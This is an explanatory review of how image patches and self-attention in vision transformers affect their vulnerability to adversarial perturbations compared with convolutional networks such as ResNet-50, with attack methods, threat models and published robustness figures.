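# Image patches and self-attention in vision transformers: their effect on adversarial vulnerability

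## How a vision transformer reads an image, and what an adversarial perturbation is

A vision transformer is a neural network that classifies an image by cutting it into square pieces, turning each piece into a vector, combining information across the vectors, and predicting the class from one of them. The design comes from language processing, where the pieces are words or parts of words. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied it to images with as few changes as possible. The standard design until then was the convolutional network, which slides small filters over the image and combines neighbouring details into larger patterns. The paper's network, ViT, scored a few percentage points below comparable convolutional networks when trained on about a million images, but matched or beat the best of them when trained on 14 million to 300 million.

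Anyone with access to either kind of network can compute a change to an image, often too faint to see, that makes the network give the wrong label. Researchers call this an adversarial perturbation. Since 2021, they have disagreed about whether dividing an image into patches and exchanging information between them through self-attention makes a network more or less vulnerable to such changes. Much of the disagreement depends on what the first layer does to a pixel, how far a change can spread in one step, and what the attacker may alter.

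### From pixels to label

Nearly all the relevant experiments use ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. The usual input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the network receives 150,528 numbers.

The most common form of ViT cuts this grid into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, without gaps or overlap. Fourteen patches fit along each side, for a total of 14 × 14 = 196. Each patch, written out as a single row, is 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers.

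The network then multiplies each row by a matrix E, which it learned in training and which is the same for all 196 image patches. The product is a vector of D numbers, the token for that image patch. In the model called ViT-Base, D is also 768, so the matrix is square and could in principle preserve all the information in the image patch. In a smaller model with D = 384, changes along at least half of the 768 independent directions in which an image patch can vary do not affect its token. Because the map is linear, adding a perturbation δ to an image patch moves its token by δE, whatever the image patch contains.

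The tokens so far contain no information about their positions in the image. The later layers treat them as an unordered set, so shuffling the tokens would just shuffle the outputs in the same way. ViT therefore adds a learned position vector to each token. Dosovitskiy and colleagues numbered the positions in a single sequence and found no significant gain from encoding rows and columns explicitly. After training, neighbouring positions had similar vectors, and the vectors reflected the row and column structure anyway.

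One more token joins the sequence at the front. This class token starts as a learned vector with no image content, and its final value is the only thing the classifier at the end uses. The full input to the main part of the network is thus a table of 197 vectors:

z₀ = [x_class; x₁E; x₂E; … ; x₁₉₆E] + E_pos

Here x₁ to x₁₉₆ are the flattened image patches, x_class is the class token and E_pos holds the 197 position vectors.

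ViT-Base passes this table through 12 blocks of identical form. Each block has two steps. In the self-attention step, tokens exchange information. In the second step a small two-layer network (an MLP, or multilayer perceptron) transforms each token separately, widening it from 768 numbers to 3,072 and narrowing it again. Before either step the block rescales every token to a standard mean and spread, an operation called layer normalisation (LN), and after either step it adds the result to what went in:

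z′ = z + Attention(LN(z))

z_next = z′ + MLP(LN(z′))

Because of this addition, called a residual connection, each block adjusts the tokens rather than replacing them. After the last block, the network normalises the class token and applies a linear classifier to it, which produces one score for each of the 1,000 categories. The highest score gives the label. Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020) point out in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* that attention has to carry information from the 196 image tokens to the class token, because nothing else connects them.

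### Self-attention

The rule for the exchange comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, who devised it for machine translation:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Three different learned linear maps turn the same table of tokens into the matrices Q, K and V. Each matrix has 197 rows, one per token. A row of Q is that token's query, a row of K its key and a row of V its value. The product QKᵀ is a 197 by 197 table. Its entry in row i and column j is the dot product of query i with key j, which measures how well the two match. The softmax takes the exponential of every entry and divides it by the sum of the exponentials in its row, so the entries in each row become positive weights that add up to one. Multiplying by V then gives every token a weighted average of all the values.

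Here d is the length of a query or key vector, which is 64 in ViT-Base, so dividing by √d shrinks the scores by a factor of eight. Vaswani and colleagues added this scaling, which is still used, because they suspected that large scores made unscaled attention perform worse. If the components of a query and a key were independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance d and would typically be around √d in size. Scores that large push the softmax towards giving one token nearly all the weight, where its gradient almost vanishes, and this hampers training.

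ViT-Base runs 12 of these operations, called heads, in parallel in each block. Each head has its own linear maps for Q, K and V, and another linear map combines the heads' outputs. With 12 blocks, the model produces 144 tables of attention weights for every image.

A trained convolution applies the same filters to every image, whereas attention computes its averaging weights from the image itself. An altered image patch can therefore affect the other tokens in two ways, by changing the value it contributes to their averages and by changing its key, and so its weight in those averages. A single attention layer also connects every position with every other, while convolutions with ordinary filters need more layers to connect positions that are farther apart. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured the distance in the image between the tokens that each ViT head combines. They found that some heads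 in the lowest layers already averaged over most of the image, while others stayed local, and that the typical distance grew with depth.

### The first layer as a convolution

For all the talk of a convolution-free design, the patch stem, meaning the cutting together with the multiplication by E, is itself a convolution of an unusual kind. A convolutional layer places a small window, the kernel, at regular intervals on the image and computes weighted sums of the values inside it. The interval is the stride. With kernel width P and stride S, the output for feature n at grid position (i, j) is

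out(n, i, j) = Σ W(n, c, u, v) · image(c, iS + u, jS + v)

where the sum runs over the colour channels c and over the offsets u and v from 0 to P − 1. Now set S equal to P. The windows no longer overlap; they tile the image exactly as the image patches do. For one feature, the sum runs over the 768 values of one image patch, each with its own weight, and that is the same dot product as between the flattened image patch and one column of E. The two operations differ only in how the weights are laid out in memory.

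*STR-Cert* (Shao, Fesser and Kwiatkowska, 2024) states that reshaping the matrix from P²C × D to D × C × P × P, where C is the number of colour channels, gives the kernel of a convolution with stride P. The paper's method proves that small perturbations cannot change a text-recognition network's output, and this equivalence allows it to treat a vision transformer's first layer with existing tools for convolutions. *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better* (Xiao, Singh and colleagues, 2021) also describes the patch stem as a convolution, and notes that such a large kernel and stride go against normal practice in convolutional networks.

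ResNet-50, the convolutional network usually used in robustness comparisons, shows how far the patch stem departs from that practice. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, gave it a first layer of 64 filters, each 7 by 7 pixels, with a stride of two. Because the stride is smaller than the filter, the windows overlap. A pixel away from the border falls inside three or four windows along each axis, so it falls inside 9 to 16 in all, compared with one in the patch stem.

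The field of view, the part of the image that can affect a single value inside the network, also grows much more slowly in ResNet-50 than in ViT. It is 7 pixels wide after the first layer. The next layer keeps only the largest value in each 3 by 3 neighbourhood, which widens the field to 11 pixels. The first group of blocks, with three 3 by 3 convolutions, widens it to 35 pixels, a little over two image patches. The second group widens it to between 90 and 100, depending on where the implementation puts the stride. It passes 224 pixels, the width of the image, only after more than thirty convolutions. By then the network has shrunk its map of the image to 14 by 14 positions. ViT has a grid of that size after its first layer and a full field of view after its second.

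### The models in the comparisons

Most of the evidence concerns a few networks, and transformers and convolutional networks include so many of each other's design features that the two terms are loose labels.

DeiT, from Touvron and colleagues, uses ViT's architecture with a different training recipe that lets it perform well when trained only on ImageNet. Some versions also learn from the outputs of a second, already trained network. The small version, DeiT-S, has 22 million parameters and is the one usually compared with ResNet-50. ResNet is a family of convolutional networks of various depths, built from blocks with residual connections like those ViT later used.

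*Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced Swin, which starts from much smaller image patches of 4 by 4 pixels and restricts self-attention to local windows. The window borders shift from one layer to the next so that information can cross them. Restricting attention to windows greatly reduces computation. Image patches of that size yield 3,136 tokens, and attention among all of them would need a table of nearly ten million weights per head. With windows of 49 tokens, the total is about 154,000.

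*XCiT* (El-Nouby, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) applies attention between features rather than between tokens. The attention weights set how much each feature of a token draws on the token's other features, and the network computes them from statistics of the whole image. Tokens therefore influence each other only indirectly in this step, and XCiT adds small convolutions after it so that neighbouring image patches can influence each other directly.

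ConvNeXt is a convolutional network made to resemble a transformer. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) started with a ResNet-50 and changed it one step at a time towards Swin, without adding attention. One change, a patch stem of 4 by 4 pixels, barely affected accuracy on clean images (79.4% to 79.5%). Before changing the architecture, they retrained the ResNet-50 with the longer schedule and stronger data augmentation customary for transformers, which raised its accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%. Comparing a transformer with a ResNet as each was originally published therefore partly compares their training recipes.

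| Model | Positions entering the main blocks | How positions exchange information | Positions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base and DeiT, 16-pixel image patches | 14 × 14 | Self-attention among all tokens | 14 × 14 |
| XCiT, 16-pixel image patches | 14 × 14 | Attention across features, plus 3 × 3 convolutions | 14 × 14 |
| Swin | 56 × 56 | Self-attention in windows of 7 × 7 tokens | 7 × 7 |
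| ResNet-50 | 56 × 56 | 3 × 3 convolutions | 7 × 7 |
| ConvNeXt | 56 × 56 | 7 × 7 convolutions, each on a single feature | 7 × 7 |

### What the attacker may change

If a classifier f correctly labels an image x as y, an adversarial perturbation is a change δ, from some allowed set, that makes f(x + δ) differ from y. The altered image x + δ is called an adversarial example, and the allowed set is called the threat model. The definition needs a restricted set because an attacker with no limits could replace x with a picture of something else.

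Most threat models limit the size of δ. An l-infinity limit applies to the largest single change, an l2 limit to the Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squared changes), and an l1 limit to the sum of the absolute changes. *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (Croce and Hein, 2022) uses limits that have become common for ImageNet with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1: 4/255 for l-infinity, 2 for l2 and 75 for l1.

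A limit of 4/255 lets the attacker shift every colour value by up to four of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest, which is difficult to notice. If all 150,528 values in the image move by the full amount, the Euclidean length of the change is (4/255) × √150,528, or about 6.1, three times the usual l2 limit. Within one image patch, the same calculation gives a maximum of (4/255) × √768, or about 0.43. The attacker can change all 196 patches by this much, but cannot exceed it in one patch by changing the others less.

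Under the l2 and l1 limits, an attacker can concentrate the perturbation in a single image patch. An l2 budget of 2 changes each value by little more than 1/255 if spread evenly over the whole image, but by about 18/255 if spread over only the 768 values in one patch. An l1 budget of 75 is enough to turn 25 pixels from black to white, all within one patch. An l-infinity attack has to change many pixels to have much effect, while an l1 attack benefits from concentrating on a few. This difference is likely to matter for a network whose first layer sorts pixels into separate tokens.

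An adversarial patch confines the perturbation to one small region. The attacker can set the pixels in that region to any values but leaves the rest of the image unchanged. The result is plainly visible, like a sticker on an object. A region of 16 by 16 pixels, which can cover one image patch, takes up 256 of 50,176 pixels, or about 0.5% of the image. Each value inside it can change by up to 255 steps, about 64 times what the l-infinity limit allows. The attacker may also choose where to put the region, from 43,681 possible positions, 196 of which line up with the grid of image patches. Croce and Hein also test attacks that may recolour 100 pixels anywhere in the image, or a frame two pixels wide around its border.

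### Finding perturbations and counting failures

No one can try every perturbation in the allowed set, so attacks search it by following the gradient. The standard method is PGD, short for projected gradient descent. It begins at the original image or at a random point close to it. It then computes how the network's loss, a number that is large when the network gives the right label a low probability, would respond to a small change in each pixel value. Under an l-infinity limit ε, it moves every value by a fixed step α in whichever direction raises the loss, and cuts back any change that has grown beyond the limit:

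δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇L), −ε, ε)

This cutting back is called projection. A second clip keeps the pixels within the valid brightness range, and the procedure repeats, typically for tens or hundreds of steps.

PGD can make a vulnerable network look robust if the step size is wrong, or if the loss is so flat around the image that the gradient gives no useful direction. AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks meant to prevent this error. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) describes it as a combination of four attacks. Two are runs of a PGD variant that adjusts its own step size, each with a different loss function. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries square-shaped changes and uses only the network's output, not its gradients. An image counts as robust if the network still labels it correctly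 after all four attacks.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. The measured figure is an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed on an image that survived. Certification methods such as STR-Cert give a lower bound, because they prove for a given image that no allowed perturbation works but may fail to find a proof where one exists. For some experiments, Singh and colleagues ran one strong attack instead of the full set and put the difference at one or two percentage points. Sampling adds further error, which at a robust accuracy of 40% is a standard error of about 1.5 points on the 1,000 images that Croce and Hein use and about 0.7 on the 5,000 that Singh and colleagues use. Gaps of a point or two between architectures are therefore weak evidence that one is more robust.

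Some studies instead report the fooling rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that the attack turns into errors. A network with 80% accuracy on clean images and a fooling rate of 90% has a robust accuracy of 80% × 10% = 8%. The two measures can rank networks differently because the fooling rate excludes images that the network misclassified before the attack.

### Adversarial training

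Plain training fits a network to unattacked images. Against attacks of the sizes given above, it usually leaves little standing. The most successful remedy is adversarial training, which Singh and colleagues write as an optimisation problem with one search nested inside another:

min over θ of Σᵢ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ)

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and xᵢ and yᵢ for the training images and their labels. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the allowed perturbation that does the most damage to the current network. In the outer minimum, the trainer chooses weights that keep even that damage small. In practice, for each batch of images, the program runs a few steps of PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights on the perturbed images. Singh and colleagues use two attack steps per batch, so each update needs roughly three times as much computation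 as in plain training.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images and protects mainly against the kind of perturbation used in training. Croce and Hein examine a ResNet-50 trained adversarially against l-infinity perturbations of 4/255. It classifies 68.2% of clean images correctly, about eight percentage points fewer than an ordinary ResNet-50. Its accuracy falls to 36.7% under the attack it was trained against, and to 15.6% under l2 and 3.1% under l1 perturbations, which were not used in its training. A claim that one network is more robust than another therefore means little unless it specifies the threat model, the attack and the kind of training.

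### The question and four answers

The literature contains four answers to whether splitting an image into patches and letting every token draw on every other makes a classifier easier or harder to fool. These answers often concern different threat models, so more than one could be right.

- Transformers are the sturdier design, at least against small perturbations spread over the whole image.
- Image patches and attention are a new weakness, because whoever controls one image patch controls an entire token and, through attention, can reach all the others.
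- Training explains the gap, and it closes once both kinds of network learn from the same data with the same recipe.
- The first layer matters more than attention, so that the thing to look at is whether a network begins with a patch stem or with a few small overlapping convolutions.

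## The case that transformers resist small whole-image perturbations better

Four research groups compared vision transformers with convolutional networks in 2021, and three of them concluded that transformers were harder to fool. The strongest form of their view is that the architecture itself makes transformers more robust. On this view, when an attacker spreads a faint change over the whole image, a transformer keeps more of its accuracy than a convolutional network of similar size because self-attention combines evidence from across the image and relies less on fine local detail. All the networks had standard, non-adversarial training, but the researchers took most of them pretrained from public collections, so the networks differed in training recipe as well as architecture.

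### Four comparisons

Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) report the widest gap, in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*. They ran AutoAttack and a 40-step PGD on 1,000 ImageNet images, with l-infinity limits from 0.001 to 0.01 for pixel values between 0 and 1. Under AutoAttack at the smallest limit, about a quarter of one brightness step, ViT-Base had a robust accuracy of 39.8%, and ViT-Small, a shallower version, 48.1%. Both had been pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 14 million images. A variant of ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 13.2%. More data did not help the convolutional side, as a ResNet-50 pretrained on 940 million photographs scored 8.1%. Shao and colleagues also checked that PGD had not stopped too early on the transformer. As they added steps, ViT-Small's loss levelled off at a lower value than a small ResNet's.

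However, training matters a good deal. In the same test, four networks with essentially the ViT-Base architecture ranged from 20.4% to 59.8%, a wider gap than the one between ViT-Base and the ResNet-50 variant.

Shao and colleagues add a comparison that does not depend on the strength of any attack. Randomised smoothing runs a classifier on many copies of an image, each with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and returns the most frequent label. If the top label has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

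R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a radius of about 0.32. At a radius of 0.5, the guarantee held for 39.7% of images with ViT-Small and 26.8% with ResNet-50. A separately trained denoiser cleaned each copy first, and even with its help ResNet-50 labelled only 47.8% of the noisy images correctly, against 64.8% for ViT-Small. Much of the certified lead therefore reflects a better tolerance of random noise.

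Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, found a gap of similar size with a 20-step PGD at 0.3/255 on 1,000 images from a 2017 competition. The most useful comparison is between ResNet-50 and a ViT-Base trained on ImageNet alone, because both learned from the same images. ViT-Base kept 31.7%, against 13.7% for ResNet-50. The transformers also resisted attacks that see only the network's output better. One of these, the Boundary Attack, uses only the predicted label and looks for the shortest perturbation that keeps it wrong. On 100 images, the perturbations it found had an average Euclidean length of 3.98 for ViT-Base and 1.74 for ResNet-50.

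Benz and colleagues report that the order can reverse at the tiny perturbation limit of 0.1/255. For instance, their ImageNet-trained ViT-Large kept 55.1% accuracy under attack, while ResNet-50 kept 64.2%. But their attack success rate counts every wrong label, including those the network gave before the attack, and ViT-Large started from 79.2% accuracy on these images while ResNet-50 started from 93.0%. Accuracy fell by 24 points for the transformer and 29 for the ResNet, so the apparent reversal comes from the difference in clean accuracy.

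The best-controlled of the four comparisons is the least favourable to the view. Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, paired ViTs with ResNets of similar size and trained both on the same three collections: ImageNet, ImageNet-21k and JFT-300M, a set of 300 million images. They fine-tuned every network on ImageNet before attacking it at 1/255. With ImageNet alone, the transformer did better in all four pairings, by 5 to 13 points. With ImageNet-21k, it did clearly better in only one. With JFT-300M, the ResNet led by 3 to 4 points in the two pairings with smaller ViTs, and the larger networks tied. They concluded that the two families were equally vulnerable to PGD.

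Their PGD attack was fairly weak. It took eight steps of an eighth of a brightness level each, just enough to reach the limit if every step pushes a pixel in the same direction. Against FGSM, which takes a single full-size step, the ResNets were more robust than the transformers when both were trained on the larger datasets. They suspect that the patch stem makes the first gradient describe a pattern coordinated over a wide area, which helps a single-step attack. The transformers' disadvantage disappears over several steps.

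*Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2021) makes the broadest claim that transformers are more robust, covering perturbations limited in l0 (the number of altered pixels), l1, l2 and l-infinity. Its detailed results are more mixed. Under PGD with an l2 limit of 2, the ViTs did better than ResNet-50. With an l-infinity limit of 1/255, ViT-Small did best, but ResNet-50 matched ViT-Large and beat ViT-Base. An attack that alters only a few pixels fooled every network on every image.

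The table gives robust accuracy for the most closely matched pairs. In the last row, this is the share of 1,000 images that a network still classified correctly after they were perturbed. All the networks had classified the original images correctly.

| Researchers and attack | l-infinity limit | Transformer and its training data | Convolutional network and its training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, AutoAttack | 0.26/255 | ViT-Base, ImageNet-21k: 39.8% | ResNet-50 variant, ImageNet: 13.2% |
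| Benz and colleagues, PGD | 0.3/255 | ViT-Base, ImageNet-21k: 36.4% | ResNet-50, ImageNet: 13.7% |
| Benz and colleagues, PGD | 0.3/255 | ViT-Base, ImageNet: 31.7% | ResNet-50, ImageNet: 13.7% |
| Bhojanapalli and colleagues, PGD | 1/255 | ViT-Base, ImageNet: 14.3% | ResNet-101, ImageNet: 2.0% |
| Bhojanapalli and colleagues, PGD | 1/255 | ViT-Base, ImageNet-21k: 10.3% | ResNet-101, ImageNet-21k: 10.5% |
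| Bhojanapalli and colleagues, PGD | 1/255 | ViT-Base, JFT-300M: 5.4% | ResNet-101, JFT-300M: 8.1% |
| Shao and colleagues, AutoAttack | 2.6/255 | ViT-Base, ImageNet-21k: 0.0% | ResNet-50 variant, ImageNet: 0.0% |
| Aldahdooh and colleagues, PGD | 4/255 | ViT-Base, ImageNet-21k: 0.5% | ResNet-50, ImageNet: 1.3% |

At the customary limit of 4/255, both kinds of network have almost no robustness. Transformers lead almost only when perturbations are smaller than one brightness step. Ordinary image files store whole steps, so saving the attacked image would round away the perturbations in the first three rows. Benz and colleagues used an attack designed to find the shortest successful perturbation, and its average Euclidean length was 0.47 for ViT-Base and 0.37 for ResNet-50. The perturbation needed to fool the transformer was therefore about a quarter longer, but both lengths are less than a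 quarter of the usual l2 limit of 2.

The transformers' lead does not extend to every kind of small change. Shao and colleagues also ran an attack that bends the image slightly instead of adding values to its pixels. ViT-Small kept 12.4% accuracy and four convolutional networks kept between 10.8% and 11.8%, a difference within sampling error.

### Averaging over many tokens

One proposed reason for the lead is dilution. Self-attention works by averaging, and averages suppress noise. Suppose that each of the 197 values carries an independent error of variance σ². The error of their average then has variance

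σ² · Σⱼ aⱼ²

where the aⱼ are the attention weights. With equal weights this comes to σ²/197, so the typical error shrinks by a factor of 14. If nearly all the weight falls on one token, nothing shrinks.

Averaging dilutes random noise, but it need not dilute an adversarial perturbation. PGD chooses the changes to all image patches together. If those changes push every value in the same direction, averaging doesn't reduce the shift. The attack can also change the attention weights. Dilution therefore explains the smoothing results well, because the noise there is random, but it is a poor explanation for robustness to PGD or AutoAttack.

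Shao and colleagues nevertheless see signs that attention helps. T2T-ViT, a transformer that builds its tokens by repeatedly merging neighbouring ones, scored 12.9% under AutoAttack with 14 blocks and 20.8% with 24. A ResNet-50 with a simple form of attention over its features scored 21.6%, more than any convolutional network without attention. ViT-Small, however, did better than ViT-Base despite having fewer blocks. The small version of Swin scored only 7.9%, which Shao and colleagues attribute to its local attention windows. If they are right, the advantage comes from global attention rather than from transformers in general.

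A network can evidently have most of ViT's robustness to small perturbations without self-attention. MLP-Mixer has the same patch stem as ViT and also lets every token influence every other, but it uses weights fixed in training instead of computing them from the image. Trained on ImageNet alone, it kept 36.6% in the PGD test by Benz and colleagues at 0.3/255, practically the same as ViT-Base, which had a larger training set. It kept 34.5% under AutoAttack in the test by Shao and colleagues.

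### Fine detail and broad shapes

The explanation with the most experimental support concerns frequency. Any image or perturbation is a sum of waves. Long waves (low frequencies) make up broad shapes, and short waves (high frequencies) make up edges, texture and grain. According to this explanation, convolutional networks learn fine patterns that correlate with certain labels in the training data, and a faint perturbation can easily change them, while transformers depend more on broad shapes, which are harder to change without a large perturbation. *How Do Vision Transformers Work?* (Park and Kim, 2022) offers a reason for this difference by describing self-attention as a low-pass filter, which lets long waves through and dampens short ones, as averaging does.

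Shao and colleagues tested this by splitting the attack. For each network they computed a PGD perturbation, converted it into a grid of 224 by 224 wave coefficients with a discrete cosine transform, kept only part of the grid, converted the result back and added it to the image. The low-frequency version kept the 32 by 32 coefficients of the longest waves and the high-frequency version a block of 192 by 192 at the other end. With PGD at a limit of 0.01, they found the following accuracies:

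| Network | Clean | Only low frequencies of the attack | Only high frequencies of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 75.7% | 55.8% | 33.4% |
| ViT-Large | 79.2% | 50.2% | 47.5% |
| ViT-Base behind a ResNet | 84.0% | 79.0% | 7.3% |
| ResNet-50 variant | 77.6% | 59.0% | 3.3% |
| ConvNeXt, small version | 82.7% | 76.4% | 6.8% |

The transformers were far better at resisting changes to fine detail. The ranking reversed for broad changes, where ViT-Large lost 29 points and ConvNeXt lost only 6. The claim that transformers better resist whole-image perturbations therefore holds for attacks that rely on fine detail, but not for some that rely on broad shapes.

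The two columns are not equally severe, since the low-frequency version keeps about 2% of the coefficients and the high-frequency version keeps 73%. The filter was also applied after the attack, so PGD did not search for the best perturbation within either band. An attack restricted to low frequencies from the start would probably do more damage to every network than these figures suggest. The experiment shows only where the harmful part of each network's own perturbation lies. Nearly all of it is in the high frequencies for the convolutional networks, while a larger share is in the low frequencies for the ViTs.

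Benz and colleagues filtered the images themselves and found a matching pattern. When they removed fine detail, the convolutional networks lost accuracy faster than the ViTs, and when they removed broad shapes, the ViTs lost accuracy fastest. MLP-Mixer behaved like the convolutional networks in both tests but was about as robust as ViT-Base under PGD, so a preference for low frequencies cannot be the whole explanation.

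Aldahdooh and colleagues found evidence both for and against the idea that perturbations against convolutional networks lie in fine detail and those against ViTs do not. They attacked 1,000 images at 4/255 and then compressed them as JPEG files, which discards fine detail. Compression cut ResNet-50's error from 98.7% to 27.9%, but ViT-Base's only from 99.5% to 90.2%, which fits the idea. Compression is no real defence, though, because ResNet-50's error rose back to 85.4% when the attack took the processing into account. From the spectra of individual perturbations, however, they concluded that those for ResNet-50 centre on low frequencies while those for ViTs spread over the whole range, which is the opposite of what the idea implies. They argue that a wider spread makes the attacker's task harder. The compression test deserves more weight than the spectra because it covers far more images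 and measures the effect on the label directly.

The account of attention as a low-pass filter also doesn't fully explain these measurements. Shao and colleagues set their cut-off at a wavelength of about 14 pixels, slightly less than the width of an image patch, so "high frequency" in their experiment means detail finer than a single patch. Attention averages between tokens, so it can dampen such detail only to the extent that the detail makes tokens differ. A fine pattern that repeats in every patch passes through the average unchanged. If ViTs ignore that pattern, either the matrix in the patch stem or the later layers must be responsible.

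Under the frequency account, a transformer with better access to local detail should be easier to fool, and Shao and colleagues report that it is. When ViT-Base took its tokens from the feature map of a convolutional network (a ResNet) instead of from raw image patches, its clean accuracy rose from 75.7% to 84.0%, but its robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the smallest perturbation limit fell from 39.8% to 27.7%. Robust accuracy fell further with T2T-ViT, which also gathers local structure before its transformer blocks, but T2T-ViT was trained only on ImageNet, so its first layers are not its only difference from the ViTs. Shao and colleagues' interpretation is that the added modules pick up edges and lines that help with ordinary images but that an attacker can exploit.

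The trade-off did not appear in every test. Aldahdooh and colleagues found that T2T-ViT and a similar hybrid were more robust than the pure ViTs under FGSM and under PGD with an l2 limit of 2. They left the ResNet hybrid out of several comparisons because it took larger images. This difference in image size also matters when comparing it with ViT-Base.

### Shift-invariance

The remaining explanation concerns a possible weakness in convolutional networks. A convolution applies the same filters everywhere, and networks such as ResNet average the results over all positions at the end. The output therefore changes little when the image shifts, a property known as shift-invariance. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) prove in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* that this property can make a network more vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

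Their example has two training images of d pixels each. One has a single white dot, of value 1, on a grey background of value 0, and the other a single black dot, of value −1. A linear classifier that is free to look at the position of the dot can place its boundary halfway between the two images, at a distance of 1 from each. A linear classifier that must give the same label to every shifted copy cannot use position. All that remains is the overall brightness, for which Singla and colleagues use the measure

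f(x) = (1/√d) · Σᵢ xᵢ

This equals 1/√d for the white dot and −1/√d for the black one, so each image lies only 1/√d from the boundary. To reach it, the attacker darkens every pixel by 1/d, a change with Euclidean length √d · (1/d) = 1/√d. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels this is 1/224, so requiring shift-invariance makes the classifier 224 times easier to fool. Singla and colleagues show that an idealised, infinitely wide convolutional network behaves the same way on such a pair, and a real network they trained came close.

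Benz and colleagues built a similar toy problem and tested three small networks on it, each with about 4.6 to 4.9 million parameters. The two images are both grey with a black stripe through the centre, vertical in one and horizontal in the other. The shortest perturbation they found had a length of 12.6 for the convolutional network, 25.1 for a fully connected network (one in which every unit takes input from every pixel) and 27.8 for a small ViT. The perturbation for the fully connected network was a single stripe of the opposite orientation through the centre. The one for the convolutional network had faint stripes all over the image, and the one for the ViT was a pattern of squares.

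Repeated stripes require a smaller perturbation than a single stripe, as a rough calculation shows. If the network adds up evidence for a horizontal stripe wherever it occurs, n faint stripes contribute n times the evidence of one, but their combined Euclidean length is only √n times as large. The attacker can therefore reach the same total evidence with a perturbation shorter by a factor of √n. Repeating the stripe does not give the attacker this advantage if the network looks for it only in the centre.

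The toy problem illustrates the idea but does not confirm the theorem. A vertical and a horizontal stripe of the same size have the same overall brightness, so a shift-invariant linear classifier could not separate them, and the convolutional network must have used something other than brightness. The measured distances are also unreliable. A second attack gave 17.4 for the convolutional network and 60.0 for the ViT, but *Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, an earlier workshop paper by Benz, Zhang and colleagues, reported 13.9 for that convolutional network. Each attack gives only an upper bound on the shortest perturbation, so the lower figures are closer to the true distances, and by those the ViT is hardly better than the fully connected network.

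Singla and colleagues then tested real data. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, they varied only the padding around the image in an otherwise identical network. This raised the share of predictions that survived a random shift from 18% to 98%, and robustness fell as the share rose. On ImageNet, they compared two ViTs with two ResNets, all trained on ImageNet-21k. The ViTs were more robust, and their predictions survived shifts somewhat less often, at 78% and 84% against 87% and 88% for the ResNets. The ViT that scored 84% was only 3 to 4 points below the ResNets, so shift-invariance is unlikely to explain much of the gap in robustness.

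They also constructed a case with the opposite result, in which the two classes consisted of waves of different frequencies. Fooling the convolutional network took a perturbation about twice as large as fooling the fully connected one (0.27 against 0.13). Shifting a wave only produces a mixture of a sine and a cosine of the same frequency, so requiring shift-invariance does not force the classes closer together. Invariance makes a network easier to fool when it shrinks the margin between classes, and nobody has measured how much it does so for photographs.

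### Perturbations carried from one family to the other

An attacker who cannot inspect the target network may compute a perturbation on another network, the source, and hope it also fools the target. In 2021, Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that this worked poorly between ViTs and ResNets trained on JFT-300M. At a perturbation size of 1/255, perturbations computed on ViTs lowered ResNets' accuracy by 0.7 to 2.5 points, and those computed on ResNets lowered ViTs' accuracy by at most 0.6 points. The same perturbations reduced the accuracy of their source networks to below 20%.

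Benz and colleagues allowed perturbations of up to 16/255, four times the usual limit. Perturbations computed on ResNet-50 made ResNet-18 misclassify 80.6% of images. ViT-Base misclassified only 17.7%, about 8 points more than it did without an attack. Perturbations computed on ViT-Base raised ResNet-50's error from 7.0% to 31.7%. Aldahdooh and colleagues observed the same asymmetry, as did Shao and colleagues, who suggest that perturbations in fine detail exploit the peculiarities of one network, whereas an attack on a ViT has to alter broader features that other networks also use.

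Mahmood, Mahmood and van Dijk (2021) reasoned in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* that if few perturbations fool both ViTs and convolutional networks, a defender can run one of each side by side. According to Shao and colleagues, Mahmood's team found this combination effective against attackers without access to the networks' weights. Mahmood's team also developed the self-attention gradient attack, which Aldahdooh and colleagues say can fool the combined defence. Perturbations that fool both kinds of network therefore exist, even if an attack on one network rarely produces them.

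*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) used an attack called MIG with a perturbation limit of 16/255. Unlike PGD, MIG averages the gradient over 20 versions of the image, from nearly black to full brightness, multiplies the average by the pixel values, and carries over momentum from earlier steps. In a trial with five models, the paper found that MIG perturbations transferred between convolutional networks and ViTs, but PGD perturbations did not.

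They then used perturbations from four small source networks, three convolutional and one ViT, to attack eight larger targets, with both plain and adversarial training. When all the networks had plain training, the targets' accuracy averaged 32.9%. Adversarially trained sources lowered it to 26.6%, and their perturbations were also stronger both from convolutional networks to ViTs and from ViTs to convolutional networks. This retest measured transfer and did not re-examine which family better resists direct attack.

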